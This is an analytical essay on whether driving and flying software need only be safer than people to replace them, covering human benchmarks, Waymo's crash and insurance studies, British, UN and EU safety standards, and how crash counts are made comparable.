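# Does software only need to be more reliable than people to replace pilots, drivers and operators?

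## The argument that automation need only beat people

Software can now do some of the work of pilots, drivers, train crews and control-room operators, whose mistakes can kill people. People often argue that it should take over once it has fewer accidents than the people it replaces, even if it still has some. Most of the public debate is about cars, especially the robotaxis that Waymo, an Alphabet company, runs in several US cities with nobody at the wheel. The same reasoning would apply to an airliner or a train.

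Written out, it runs as follows.

1. People doing the job have accidents at some rate, h.
2. Software doing the same job has accidents at a lower rate, a.
3. The amount of harm is what should decide who does the job.
4. Replacing the people with the software changes nothing else that matters.
5. So the software should replace them.

The fifth line follows from the first four. An analyst can at least try to measure the two rates, but the claims that harm alone should decide the matter and that nothing else changes are judgements. People who find the conclusion obvious have usually made both judgements without noticing.

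### Rates, exposure and harm

An accident rate is a number of accidents of some stated kind divided by exposure, which is the amount of activity in which an accident could have happened: miles driven, say, or flights. The rate for a stated group of people doing the job is the human benchmark. Dividing a by h gives the rate ratio, so a ratio of 0.5 means half as many accidents for the same exposure. The harm that a switch to software avoids is then

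exposure × (h − a).

The benchmark for American roads is 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. It comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), which estimates 36,640 deaths over about 3.32 trillion miles. Suppose software drove one mile in every hundred and halved the death rate on those miles to 0.55, a figure invented for the example. One per cent of the mileage is 33.2 billion miles, or 332 times 100 million, so the software would save 332 × (1.10 − 0.55), or about 183 lives a year.

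If the software were barely better than people, with a rate of 1.00, the saving on that one per cent would drop to about 33 lives. Across all US driving, the same advantage would save about 3,300 lives a year. The argument is urgent because even a small advantage saves many lives over enough driving, and each year of delay loses that year's saving.

The death rate that software has to beat is falling. NHTSA's figure was 1.38 deaths per 100 million miles in 2021 and has fallen every year since, so software that killed 1.2 people per 100 million miles would have been safer than human drivers in 2021 but more dangerous than them in 2025. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (November 2026) gives a still lower estimate of 1.02 for January to June 2026, based on 16,750 deaths. The rate is usually lower in the first half of a year than over the whole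 year. In 2025 it was 1.05 for the first half and 1.10 for the full year, which is the latest annual figure.

Accident counts show whether software or people do less harm only if their accidents are about equally severe. Accidents can become rarer while the average harm from each one rises. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, reported in July 2026 that fatal accidents on scheduled airline flights fell from 10 in 2024 to 4 in 2025, while deaths rose from 296 to 387. One accident killed 260 people. If software had half as many accidents as people, but each was three times as deadly, the death toll would rise by half. Unlike crashes per mile, deaths per mile account for severity.

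### When the software is really doing the job

The second premise requires a rate for software doing the job, but much of the evidence people offer for or against it comes from cars in which a person was still driving or was supposed to be watching. The standard vocabulary for driving automation comes from the engineering body SAE International, whose *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels.

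| Level | Name | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | The person drives; the car may warn or step in for a moment |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | The person drives, with sustained help on steering or speed |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | The software handles steering and speed; the person must watch throughout |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | The software drives in certain conditions; the person must take over when it asks |
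| 4 | High Driving Automation | The software drives alone within its operating domain |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | The software drives alone anywhere a person could |

The operating domain is the set of places, roads, speeds and weather the system is designed for. The level depends on which feature is switched on, so a car can change levels during a single trip. The level also describes the role the design gives the person, regardless of what the person is doing. SAE still counts someone who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control as the driver.

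The most important distinction in accident statistics is between supervised operation, in which a person watches and can take over, and driverless operation, in which there is no human driver in the vehicle, though remote staff may give advice. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2 system, while Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* rightly objects to critics who use crashes of supervised cars to argue for restrictions on driverless ones. Enthusiasts can make the same mistake with a supervised car's accident rate, which measures the software and the person together and can look good because the person kept catching the software's errors. The article reports that in Google's early testing in California, safe operation required the test driver to take over 69 times in 424,331 miles. Google estimated from simulations that 13 of those events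 would otherwise have ended in contact with another object, and none of the 13 would have appeared in a crash count.

### The public case for replacement

In RAND's *To Hit the Road, Driverless Cars Must Be Safe, Not Perfect* (2015), the information scientist Nidhi Kalra argued that driverless cars should be allowed on the road once they are safer than the average human driver, because waiting for perfection would needlessly prolong the risks that human drivers pose. She saw reason to expect the cars to become safer eventually, since software will not be drunk, tired or distracted. But she saw no easy way to show that they had, because crashes, at about 185 per 100 million miles, seemed to her too rare for anyone to prove it by driving the cars around and comparing their record with that of human drivers.

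A decade later the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin made a stronger claim in the *New York Times*. He believed driverless cars had reached the point at which medical researchers end a trial early, because the treatment works so well that it would be unethical to keep giving anyone the placebo. With more than 39,000 Americans dying on the roads in a year, he believed there was "a public health imperative" to expand driverless cars quickly. Schneier quotes the central passage in his December 2025 blog post *AI vs. Human Drivers*.

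His evidence is Waymo's record. In May 2026 Slotkin and the cardiologist Eric Topol published Doximity's *An Open Letter from the Medical Community on America’s Road Deaths*, which cites a study of 56.7 million driverless miles. The study found 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers had on the same streets, a rate ratio of 0.15. A few months later, Slotkin's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* cited Waymo's own figure of 94% fewer such crashes over more than 220 million miles, a ratio of 0.06. Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026) pointed out that Waymo employees wrote the 56.7-million-mile study. Slotkin says that neither he nor Topol is paid for the advocacy or has a financial interest in any driverless-car company. Because the ratios combine serious injuries and deaths, simply multiplying them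 by the national death rate would not give the number of lives saved.

Kalra's threshold is any advantage over the average driver, but Slotkin's analogy depends on an enormous advantage, since no one stops a drug trial early over a rate ratio of 0.95. If Waymo's figures hold up, they justify a great deal of deployment because they show a much larger advantage than the argument requires. They don't settle whether software that was only slightly better than people ought to replace them.

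Slotkin answers some objections better than others. In New Hampshire Public Radio's *Why one trauma doctor sees self-driving cars as a 'public health breakthrough'* (2025), he agreed that robotaxis passing stopped school buses was serious, but said that human drivers do it illegally hundreds of thousands of times a year and that a software update can quickly fix the robotaxis' mistake. Updating every car at once is an advantage over retraining drivers one at a time, although Skeptic notes that officials in Austin reported more such incidents after an earlier update. His comparison with human drivers is weaker, because they cover trillions of miles and Waymo's cars a few hundred million, so a raw count of human violations cannot show who is worse. Slotkin himself makes this complaint in a later essay about federal crash reporting, which requires companies to report crashes but not the miles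 driven.

### The Green Book's objection

Schneier sets the surgeon's argument beside one from *Driving Intelligence: The Green Book* (Bishop and Seiberth, 2026), which uses the same medical comparison to reach the opposite conclusion. The book argues that if a trial of a new drug had led to as many deaths and injuries as trials of autonomous vehicles have, the authorities would have halted it and investigated, yet manufacturers go on testing on public roads. The book also rejects the reply that human drivers would have caused such deaths anyway, because a company testing a cancer drug cannot avoid the rules by pointing out that people die of cancer in any case.

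Several of Schneier's readers replied that this misdescribes drug trials. People die during trials of cancer drugs, and a trial is stopped, roughly, when there are more deaths among the patients who get the drug than among those who do not. The readers are right about this. A control group measures how many people would have died anyway, and rejecting that comparison would rule out most of modern medicine. The number of deaths is also smaller than the passage suggests if only driverless operation is counted. Slotkin counts two deaths and one serious injury in crashes involving driverless Waymos, and says that the Waymo was at fault in none of them.

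Part of the objection still holds after this correction. Patients in a drug trial have consented to it, and the sponsor has to report serious harms however well the drug is doing in the overall comparison, whereas a pedestrian crossing the road in front of a robotaxi hasn't consented to the risk. On this reading, the Green Book passage disputes the third premise, that the amount of harm settles the question, and calls for someone other than the manufacturer to investigate each death, even if the accident rate is good.

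A crash involving Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, gives that demand some support. In October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car ran her over and then, pulling over as its programming required, dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its report to federal regulators. The clinicians behind the open letter seem to accept the need for outside checks, since they ask for independent audits that compare companies' figures with police reports, insurance claims and medical records. The two medical analogies are therefore closer than they first appear, though the writers who drew them still disagree about whether deployment should go ahead during the checking.

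### What else replacement changes

The fourth premise, that nothing else changes, is false as stated, and advocates of replacement acknowledge this. Slotkin concedes that safety data cannot address the fear of losing driving jobs, because that fear is not a misperception. The open letter calls foreseeable and unaddressed displacement "its own kind of preventable harm." Other effects are favourable, such as the improvements in mobility, congestion and land use that Kalra expected. Some effects do not appear in crash records. When a substation fire cut the power in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars met thousands of dark traffic signals and sent requests to remote staff faster than the staff could answer. Stopped cars clustered at junctions, but none crashed and nobody was hurt.

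Replacing human drivers can also change the rates themselves. Kalra wondered whether pedestrians would start stepping out in front of cars they trusted to stop. Slotkin instead expects robotaxis to make everyone else's driving safer, and gave a hypothetical example in which 30% adoption cuts deaths by 40%. Under the simple formula, if the miles that software takes over are as dangerous as the rest, even perfect software driving 30% of all miles would prevent only 30% of deaths. The other 10 percentage points would have to come from the effect on other drivers. Slotkin cites published data as evidence of an early benefit of this kind but says that no one knows the complete answer.

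### Why the bar is modest on roads and very high in airliners

Airline flying has a far more demanding benchmark. ICAO counted four fatal accidents in about 38 million flights in 2025, a rate of 0.11 per million departures, down from 0.27 the year before. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), counted eight in 38.7 million flights; its definition also includes charter and repositioning flights, which probably explains part of the gap. IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) lists one fatal accident for 2023 and seven for 2024, so a five-year average is a steadier benchmark than a single year. That average was one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights over 2021–2025, compared with one per 3.5 million over 2012–2016.

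The airline benchmark is measured per flight and the road benchmark per mile, so they are hard to compare directly. Both are high in absolute terms. At one death per 91 million miles, someone driving 10,000 miles a year would take about nine thousand years to reach the average interval. The road benchmark is easier to beat than it would otherwise be because it averages over everyone who drives, including people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Distracted driving alone killed 3,208 people in the US in 2024, about 8% of all road deaths, so software that was exactly as skilled as the ordinary driver but never got distracted could beat the average by up to that much. The airline benchmark offers fewer such easy gains because it is the record of licensed professionals, normally two to a cockpit, who already work with a good deal of automation.

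Automation could also save far fewer lives in airliners than on roads. Perfect software could have saved at most the 36,640 people who died on American roads in 2025, and at most 387 people in airliners worldwide. The airliner figure would be lower in practice, because some accidents have nothing to do with how the crew flew. That small gain has to be weighed against the harm if the software falls slightly short. Software that completed 999,999 of every million flights without a fatal accident would have about 39 fatal accidents a year at today's traffic, compared with about seven at the five-year average rate for human crews.

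## Choosing which human the software must beat

The American road benchmark is an average across all drivers, in old cars and new ones. Anyone who asks whether software is safer than "a human" has to choose which group of humans to compare it with, and the same software can pass or fail depending on that choice.

### The average driver and the sober one

The average driver is the easiest to measure, because official records combine all drivers' crashes and miles. In *Rise of the machines*, for example, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's cars with all human drivers in the same areas. The average also fits the public-health argument, since an estimate of the lives at stake has to include the deaths that drunk drivers cause. But a sober person deciding whether to take a robotaxi is already safer than the average driver, and needs to know whether the software is safer than a sober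 driver.

The average driver can be a much easier benchmark to beat than an unimpaired one. Suppose, for illustration, that impaired drivers cause 30% of road deaths while driving 1% of the miles. Everyone else then causes 70% of the deaths over 99% of the miles, so their death rate per mile is 71% of the average (0.70 ÷ 0.99). Software that is 20% better than average has a death rate of 80% of the average, which is about 13% worse than the rate for unimpaired drivers (0.80 ÷ 0.71 ≈ 1.13).

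In general, if impaired drivers cause a share d of the deaths over a share m of the miles, the sober rate is

h × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − m),

where h is the average rate. The answer depends mostly on d. If impaired drivers covered 3% of the miles instead of 1%, the sober rate would still be 72% of the average. The calculation charges each death to the driver who caused it, so it is only fair if the software's rate also leaves out deaths that other people caused.

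For every 1,000 deaths under human driving, the same numbers give these results:

| Whose miles | Share of miles | Deaths with people driving | Deaths with the software driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired drivers | 1% | 300 | 8 |
| Everyone else | 99% | 700 | 792 |
| All drivers | 100% | 1,000 | 800 |

Replacing every driver saves 200 lives, even though it makes 99% of driving more dangerous. The software would save 292 lives if only the impaired drivers switched, but cause 92 more deaths if only the sober ones did. Whether mediocre software saves lives therefore depends on whose driving it replaces as well as on its accident rate. A robotaxi that picks people up outside bars at closing time does far more good than an identical one that carries sober commuters.

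Supporters of the average benchmark can reply that waiting for software to beat a sober driver would lose those 200 lives. That is right if everyone switches, or if drunk and sober people switch in proportion to how much they drive. It is less convincing if mostly careful drivers switch first. Police checks and ignition locks can also stop some drunk people from driving, and the more they do, the closer the average driver comes to the sober one. The sober driver is the safer benchmark for a regulator who can't predict who will switch, since software that beats it reduces deaths whether it replaces drunk or sober driving.

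### People who drive for a living

A robotaxi competes most directly with taxi and ride-hailing drivers, so a professional driver is a natural standard for deciding whether software should take over the job. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) describes a study by Chen and Shladover that compared crash rates in San Francisco for Uber drivers, supervised automated cars, driverless Waymos and driverless Cruise cars. The choice is easier for airliners, because the two-pilot crew are the only people the software could replace.

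The term "professional driver" covers a wide range of ability. Many ride-hailing drivers hold only an ordinary licence, while driving examiners have passed much harder tests. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering comparing automated lane-keeping systems with a driver near the top of that range, one skilled enough to enter the examiner training programme at CBR, the Dutch driving-test agency. But a driving test measures how well someone can drive, and even a skilled driver can be tired or in a hurry the next day.

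### People in newer cars

Many new cars can brake by themselves or warn a driver who drifts out of a lane. If the realistic alternative to a robotaxi is a person driving one of these cars, a benchmark full of older vehicles makes the software look better than it should. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re addressed this in a 2024 study of insurance claims by using a separate benchmark for people driving recent vehicles.

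The study counted third-party liability claims, in which someone seeks payment from the insurer of another vehicle they hold responsible. In 25.3 million driverless miles across San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, Waymo's cars had nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury. The researchers compared Waymo's claims per mile with those of all drivers in the same regions, and then with those of people driving latest-generation vehicles, which have modern driver assistance.

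| Human benchmark | Waymo's property-damage claims | Waymo's bodily-injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| All drivers | 88% fewer | 92% fewer |
| Drivers of latest-generation vehicles | 86% fewer | 90% fewer |

These percentages imply that the whole driving population would have had about 75 property-damage claims and 25 injury claims over the same distance, and drivers of latest-generation vehicles about 64 and 20. Drivers of the newer cars therefore had about 14% fewer property-damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims, though both figures are rough because the published percentages are rounded. Software that was only 10% better than the average driver would still be worse than drivers of the newer cars.

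Waymo's lead is so large that changing the benchmark hardly matters. Even a sober driver in a new car would probably not match Waymo. If being sober cut a driver's injury claims to 71% of the average, as in the invented example about deaths, and a newer car cut them by a further 20%, that driver's rate would be 57% of the average. Waymo's rate was 8% of the average, about one-seventh of the sober driver's. This estimate is rough because it applies a ratio for deaths to injury claims, but the sober driver would have to be many times better than average to change the conclusion.

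The study's comparison with human drivers has limits. Both benchmarks include drunk and distracted drivers. People who buy recent cars may also differ from other drivers in age, income or caution, so the equipment may not account for all of the 14% and 20% reductions. Liability claims also measure responsibility more than total harm. When another driver runs into the back of a stationary Waymo, for example, the claim normally goes to that driver's insurer. Waymo (2024) highlights this, presenting the results as strong evidence that the company was not responsible for the vast majority of its cars' collisions. The company also supplied the data about its own cars.

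The newer-vehicle benchmark will become harder to beat. Jang treats it as a measure of the technological frontier for human-driven cars, and the technology in today's newest cars will become ordinary as people scrap their old ones. Software whose accident rate stays the same will compare less well with the benchmark over time.

### Waymo's model of an attentive driver

Nobody can measure the accident rate of drivers who are always attentive, because every driver sometimes glances at the controls or reaches for something. Waymo therefore built NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), a computer model of a driver who is sober and has their eyes on the danger.

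One part of the model predicts when the driver starts to respond. In a laboratory, an experimenter can flash a light and time how long someone takes to press the brake. Traffic seldom provides such a clear starting signal, since a car drifting towards the next lane becomes a threat gradually. The response-time model, which Engström and colleagues at Waymo published in 2022, measures response time from when events begin to contradict what the driver expects. For instance, the driver expects the other car to stay in its lane, and evidence against this builds up as the car drifts. The predicted response comes sooner if the contradiction quickly becomes obvious. The researchers fitted the model to recordings of real drivers in crashes and near-crashes, so it has no single reaction time for every situation.

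A second part of the model decides what the driver does next. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) explains that Waymo simulates braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps whichever turns out best. A real person has to pick one without knowing how the others would have turned out, so in this respect the model is better than even a perfectly attentive human.

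Waymo's researchers tested the model on reconstructions of fatal crashes. When it replaced the driver who had to respond to another road user's surprising move, the risk of serious injury fell by 84%. This is good evidence that the model sets a demanding standard, but it doesn't show that attention alone would prevent 84% of serious injuries on the road. The reconstructions leave out similar conflicts in which drivers avoided a fatal crash, so even a model of an ordinary driver might do better than the people in these cases. The figure also leaves out crashes that the modelled driver would have started.

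Waymo's software must do about as well as the model, or better, in simulations where other road users do something dangerous. Many of these simulations are built from test-track recordings. Waymo groups the scenarios by the type of conflict and by who else is involved, so that good results with cars can't offset poor results with cyclists. The software doesn't have to beat the model in every variation. Waymo used this test, among others, to decide when its cars were ready to run without drivers in San Francisco and Phoenix.

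The test covers only emergencies that other road users start, and it excludes failures of the car's own sensors, which Waymo examines separately. It also does not weight scenarios by how often they happen on real roads, so Kusano and colleagues do not use it to estimate a crash rate. It lets Waymo compare the software with a good driver before anyone has to ride in the car, when there are no driverless miles to count.

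One concern is that Waymo wrote the human standard its own software has to meet. Waymo employees and researchers at Delft University of Technology wrote *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), which presents a newer model of how people avoid collisions. Waymo paid for part of the Delft work, and according to the paper, patent applications may describe some of its techniques. Company researchers may well be best placed to build such a model, but outsiders need access to the model and its data to check whether the imaginary driver responds as early as an attentive person would.

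### The careful and competent driver in British law

British law holds human drivers to the standard of a "careful and competent" driver, according to the government's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 extends this standard to software. It requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles with the aims that authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that British roads should be safer with these vehicles than without them. The second aim matters because a vehicle could meet the first and still make the roads less safe, for example if cheap robotaxi rides put many more cars on the road.

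The wording came after years of disagreement about the right human. The Law Commissions, the official bodies that review the law in England and Wales and in Scotland, considered three standards in their work leading up to a 2022 report:

- as safe as a competent and careful driver;
- as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault;
- safer overall than the average driver.

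Everyone who replied to the Commissions' consultation wanted automated vehicles to be safer than people in general, but they agreed on nothing more. The Commissions left the choice to ministers.

The government published its draft statement in June 2026 in a consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026). The draft sets the standard at a careful and competent driver. According to the paper, this is higher than the average driver, because the average includes people who are impaired or distracted and people who have the skills but don't always take care. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence had found the standard too low for machines with such good sensors. Ministers answered that nobody had defined a measurable standard above it, and that inventing one would add to the international requirements and delay vehicles that could save lives. The responses support the point about measurability,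 since many of the behaviours respondents listed for a better-than-careful driver matched what others expected of a careful one.

The draft describes careful and competent driving as controlling the vehicle, anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules, dealing properly with other road users and adapting to conditions. It sets no numerical target such as "x% fewer collisions". The government's main reason is that Britain has no large driverless fleet, so for some years there will be too few miles driven to show whether a vehicle meets such a target, and officials must decide whether to authorise a vehicle before its collision rate can be known.

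This approach assumes that vehicles which behave like careful drivers will also crash as rarely as careful drivers do. The assumption is reasonable for people, and driving tests depend on it. Someone who handles an hour of traffic well has probably also learned to deal with many situations that didn't come up. But software might drive well in front of an examiner and then misread an odd object that any learner would recognise. The Act guards against this by requiring ministers to monitor the fleet and report on its performance every year.

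Under one of the draft principles, if a manufacturer uses accident rates, any human data should come from comparable places and adequately represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. This makes the average driver a poor benchmark. Waymo's published comparisons use American roads and ordinary American drivers. The consultation paper cites them as encouraging evidence of how the software compares with the average driver, but under this principle they could not by themselves show that a vehicle meets the standard in Birmingham. Showing that would require either an estimate of the accident rate for sober drivers, along the lines of the calculation above, or something like Waymo's model fitted to British driving.

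The statement is not yet law. BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, gave 9 September 2026 as the closing date for the consultation and expected the final version to go before Parliament in 2027.

### The UN and EU rules

A similar standard is about to apply much more widely. In June 2026 the United Nations body that harmonises vehicle rules voted for a regulation on automated driving that requires software to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to UN News (2026), the regulation also requires manufacturers to run audited safety management systems, show that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk, and report on their vehicles' performance after they go on sale.

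The rules are not in force yet. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object to the rules, provisionally called Regulation 185. They take effect unless more than a fifth of those countries object. In *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* (CTV News), the secretary of the UN working party on automated vehicles predicted that they would enter into force in January 2027. The UN body adopted identical rules under a second treaty, and the United States backed the move. Earlier in the year, NHTSA (2026) had asked for public comments on the draft, including how it might relate to future American rules.

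The European Union's existing rules for fully automated vehicles, published on its legal database, EUR-Lex, put the test differently. They call for manufacturers to document that the driving system is "free of unreasonable safety risks" to passengers and other road users. The word "unreasonable" leaves the standard open, and how humans drive is one obvious guide. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules, with effect from 24 March 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) explains that the amendment added provisions for cars that park themselves and removed the cap on how many of those manufacturers could sell.

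None of this specifies exactly how good a competent and careful driver is. The session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe UN rules that depend more on the manufacturer's safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, than on fixed tests with a pass mark. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), Britain proposed guidance in May 2026 that asks each manufacturer to explain how it works out and applies the human standard, with allowance for national differences. A later draft, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, accepts models of a reference driver as well as lists of good behaviour, with no presumption that either is better.

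That flexibility lets regulators approve very different designs without waiting for agreement on a single human benchmark. It also means two companies could both promise to match a careful driver, one using a model like Waymo's and the other a checklist like Britain's. The officials who approve the vehicles will have to judge whether each company's imaginary driver is careful enough.

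## Counting accidents the same way on both sides

An analyst who has chosen a human benchmark still has to count accidents by the same rule for people and for software, but the official American records use very different rules for each. Drivers often don't report a scraped bumper, while until 2025 robotaxi companies had to report almost any contact to the federal government. Dividing the two official counts by the miles driven therefore compares people's more serious crashes with all of the software's crashes, including scrapes.

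### What companies report and what people report

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes in which automated driving was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The reports include many trivial events. Teoh and colleagues used them to compare Waymo with human drivers, and found entries for a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park, small debris under the wheels and a parking gate that came down on a car.

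People generally have to report a crash to the police only if someone is hurt or the damage passes a threshold, which is $1,000 in California and Texas. Many don't report a crash even then. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund, gives fear of higher premiums as one reason. Driverless-car companies have the opposite incentive, because failing to report a crash can get them into serious trouble with the regulator.

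Under-reporting is the share of accidents that never enters the official record. Blincoe, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)*, estimated that US police never hear of about 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of crashes that injure someone. The unreported injuries are mostly minor or moderate. Unreported crashes are more than half of all crashes but account for 19% of the economic cost.

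Other countries' records have similar gaps. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) cites research that found no police record for about two-thirds of road injuries in Queensland, and a study of almost 60,000 casualties in France that found a police reporting rate of 38%. In New Zealand, police recorded fewer than two-thirds of the vehicle occupants hospitalised after crashes. Under-reporting makes human drivers look safer than they are, which biases comparisons against the software.

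The federal order also covers Level 2 cars, for which the bias can be in the opposite direction. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that some manufacturers receive crash data from their cars almost at once, while others may learn of a crash only if the owner contacts them. A manufacturer with poor data links can therefore report fewer crashes than a rival whose cars are no more dangerous.

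### Ways to make the counts comparable

One remedy is to add an estimate of unreported crashes to the human count, as Waymo's researchers have done. This works only if those crashes resemble the small incidents that companies report, which is hard to check when the human crashes left no record. Under-reporting also varies between countries, severities and kinds of road user, as *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) points out, so a correction that is right for minor collisions may be wrong for crashes that injure cyclists.

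Researchers can instead count only crashes that are hard to hide, such as those that set off an airbag or seriously injure someone. This removes most of the difference in reporting, though police can miss even hospital cases, as the New Zealand figures show. It also leaves a much smaller sample. From 2021 to 2024, driverless Waymos had only two crashes that companies reported as causing serious injury.

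Insurance claims, which Waymo and Swiss Re used, don't depend on police reports. Someone with a dented door has much the same reason to claim whether a person or a computer was driving the other car. But few researchers can get the data, and liability claims leave out most crashes in which the insured car was blameless. Studies that put recording equipment in ordinary people's cars can also record minor bumps, but they cover limited places and periods.

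The remaining approach is to read the companies' descriptions of their crashes and keep only the police-reportable ones, meaning those serious enough that an ordinary driver would be expected to tell the police. Researchers then compare these with the crashes that human drivers did report. Police data are available across the United States, so the human sample can be large and come from the same cities. The weakness is that someone has to judge what an ordinary driver would have done.

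### The IIHS study

Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions. They started with every report that companies filed on highly automated cars between July 2021 and December 2024, and narrowed them down as follows.

| What the researchers kept | Number |
|---|---|
| All reports | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents | 977 |
| Usable crashes on public roads with the automation engaged | 736 |
| Crashes that were, or might be, police-reportable | 159 |
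| Those involving Waymo's cars | 89 |
| Those involving Waymo's cars in driverless operation | 64 |

The first cut removed duplicate reports. General Motors had filed reports on the same crashes as its subsidiary Cruise, for example, and companies often sent several updates about one crash. The next cut removed 239 incidents that happened on private property, happened while a person was driving, or were not crashes. Two more had descriptions too incomplete to judge.

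For each of the remaining 736 crashes, the researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They left out the sensors because a light knock can break one, and repairs can cost far more than $1,000. If an airbag deployed, they answered yes. If someone complained of pain but then left the scene, they judged a police report unlikely. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they settled the other cases by discussion. They answered yes for 80 crashes and maybe for 79, and counted both groups, which makes the robotaxis look worse if some of the maybes were trivial.

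Turning counts into rates required mileage, which only Waymo publishes in enough detail. Its cars had covered about 50 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. People had driven about 222 billion miles in those urban areas, and police had recorded 901,525 crash involvements. A collision between two human drivers counts as two involvements, one for each driver. Both the Waymo and human figures exclude freeways.

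Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles and the human rate was 4.06, a rate ratio of 0.32 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40). The interval allows for chance in the number of crashes but not for mistakes in deciding which crashes to count.

The same cars on the same roads can look much more dangerous than people, slightly safer or far safer, depending on how the analyst treats minor crashes. Of the 736 usable crashes, 372 involved driverless Waymos, a rate of 7.4 per million miles. Comparing that rate directly with the human one would make Waymo look 83% worse than people instead of 68% better. Adding unreported human crashes, using the national percentages from Blincoe and colleagues, would raise the human rate to about 8.3 and make Waymo look roughly 10% better.

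Even so, the result would reverse only if the researchers had misjudged many minor crashes. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 police-reportable crashes over the same distance. Its count would reach that number only if the researchers had wrongly dismissed 139 of the 308 driverless Waymo crashes they set aside, or 45%.

The researchers also checked their judgements against police involvement recorded in the federal data. Police were involved in 68% of the crashes they had marked yes, 42% of the maybes and 16% of those they had dismissed, which suggests the coding was sensible. They also concluded that they had probably counted too many crashes, but their percentages do not clearly support this. By those percentages, about 180 crashes across all the companies had some police involvement, more than the 159 the researchers counted. Raising Waymo's 64 crashes in the same proportion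 would move the rate ratio from 0.32 to about 0.36. Police involvement is an imperfect test, since officers may take an interest in a minor robotaxi collision that they would ignore between two ordinary cars.

### Which crashes became rarer

Waymo's advantage varied with the type of crash.

| Type of crash | Waymo's crashes | Rate ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
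| Crashes with a nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11–0.32 |
| Single-vehicle crashes | 4 | 0.15 | 0.06–0.40 |
| Side-on and angled collisions | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26–0.59 |
| Running into the car ahead | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| Another car running into the back | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| Crashes involving a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |

The largest reductions were in the crashes a driver can do most to prevent, such as running into the car ahead or hitting something when no other vehicle is involved. This pattern fits software that drives better than people, and generous coding alone would be unlikely to produce it. The cyclist figure is worse than the human benchmark, but it is based on three crashes, and its interval includes both a large advantage over people and a serious problem. The federal data contained no fatal crashes of highly automated cars during the study period.

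Teoh and colleagues limit their conclusion to Waymo's driverless cars in the places where they were operating. Nobody could do the same calculation for the robotaxi companies Cruise or Zoox, because neither published the necessary mileage. The researchers also warn that a lower crash rate than people's does not by itself make a car "safe," and that companies had redacted parts of most crash descriptions and all of some. They consider their method unsustainable because three people cannot keep reading every report as the fleets grow.

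### Pitfalls in the federal crash reports

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, instead used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 to read and sort federal reports on automated cars from 2021 to 2026, which came to 2,450 separate incidents after exclusions. Jang compared the mix of crashes in these reports with the mix in a national sample of police-reported crashes. Because this doesn't involve calculating crash rates, it needs no mileage and can include every company that files reports. However, it cannot show whether automated cars crash more or less often than people.

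When Jang had the model apply a similar reasonable-person test to the crashes that IIHS had covered, it marked about 27% as definitely or possibly police-reportable, compared with the human researchers' 22%. That is fairly close for such a subjective question. But the model's classifications also tended to follow the companies' accounts. In 26 crashes, the recorded damage showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model classified it that way in only seven. It also marked 20 of 112 crashes with airbag deployments as not police-reportable, because the descriptions did not mention the airbags. The coded fields recorded them, so an analyst should check both the descriptions and the fields.

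Jang also measured how much three features of the federal data can mislead researchers. One is towing, which analysts often treat as a sign of a serious crash because people rarely have a car towed if they can drive it home. But robotaxi companies may send a tow truck after a light knock because the car cannot resume driving itself. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which only the other vehicle was. Damage alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because the automated car was usually the one that had been hit, often while stationary.

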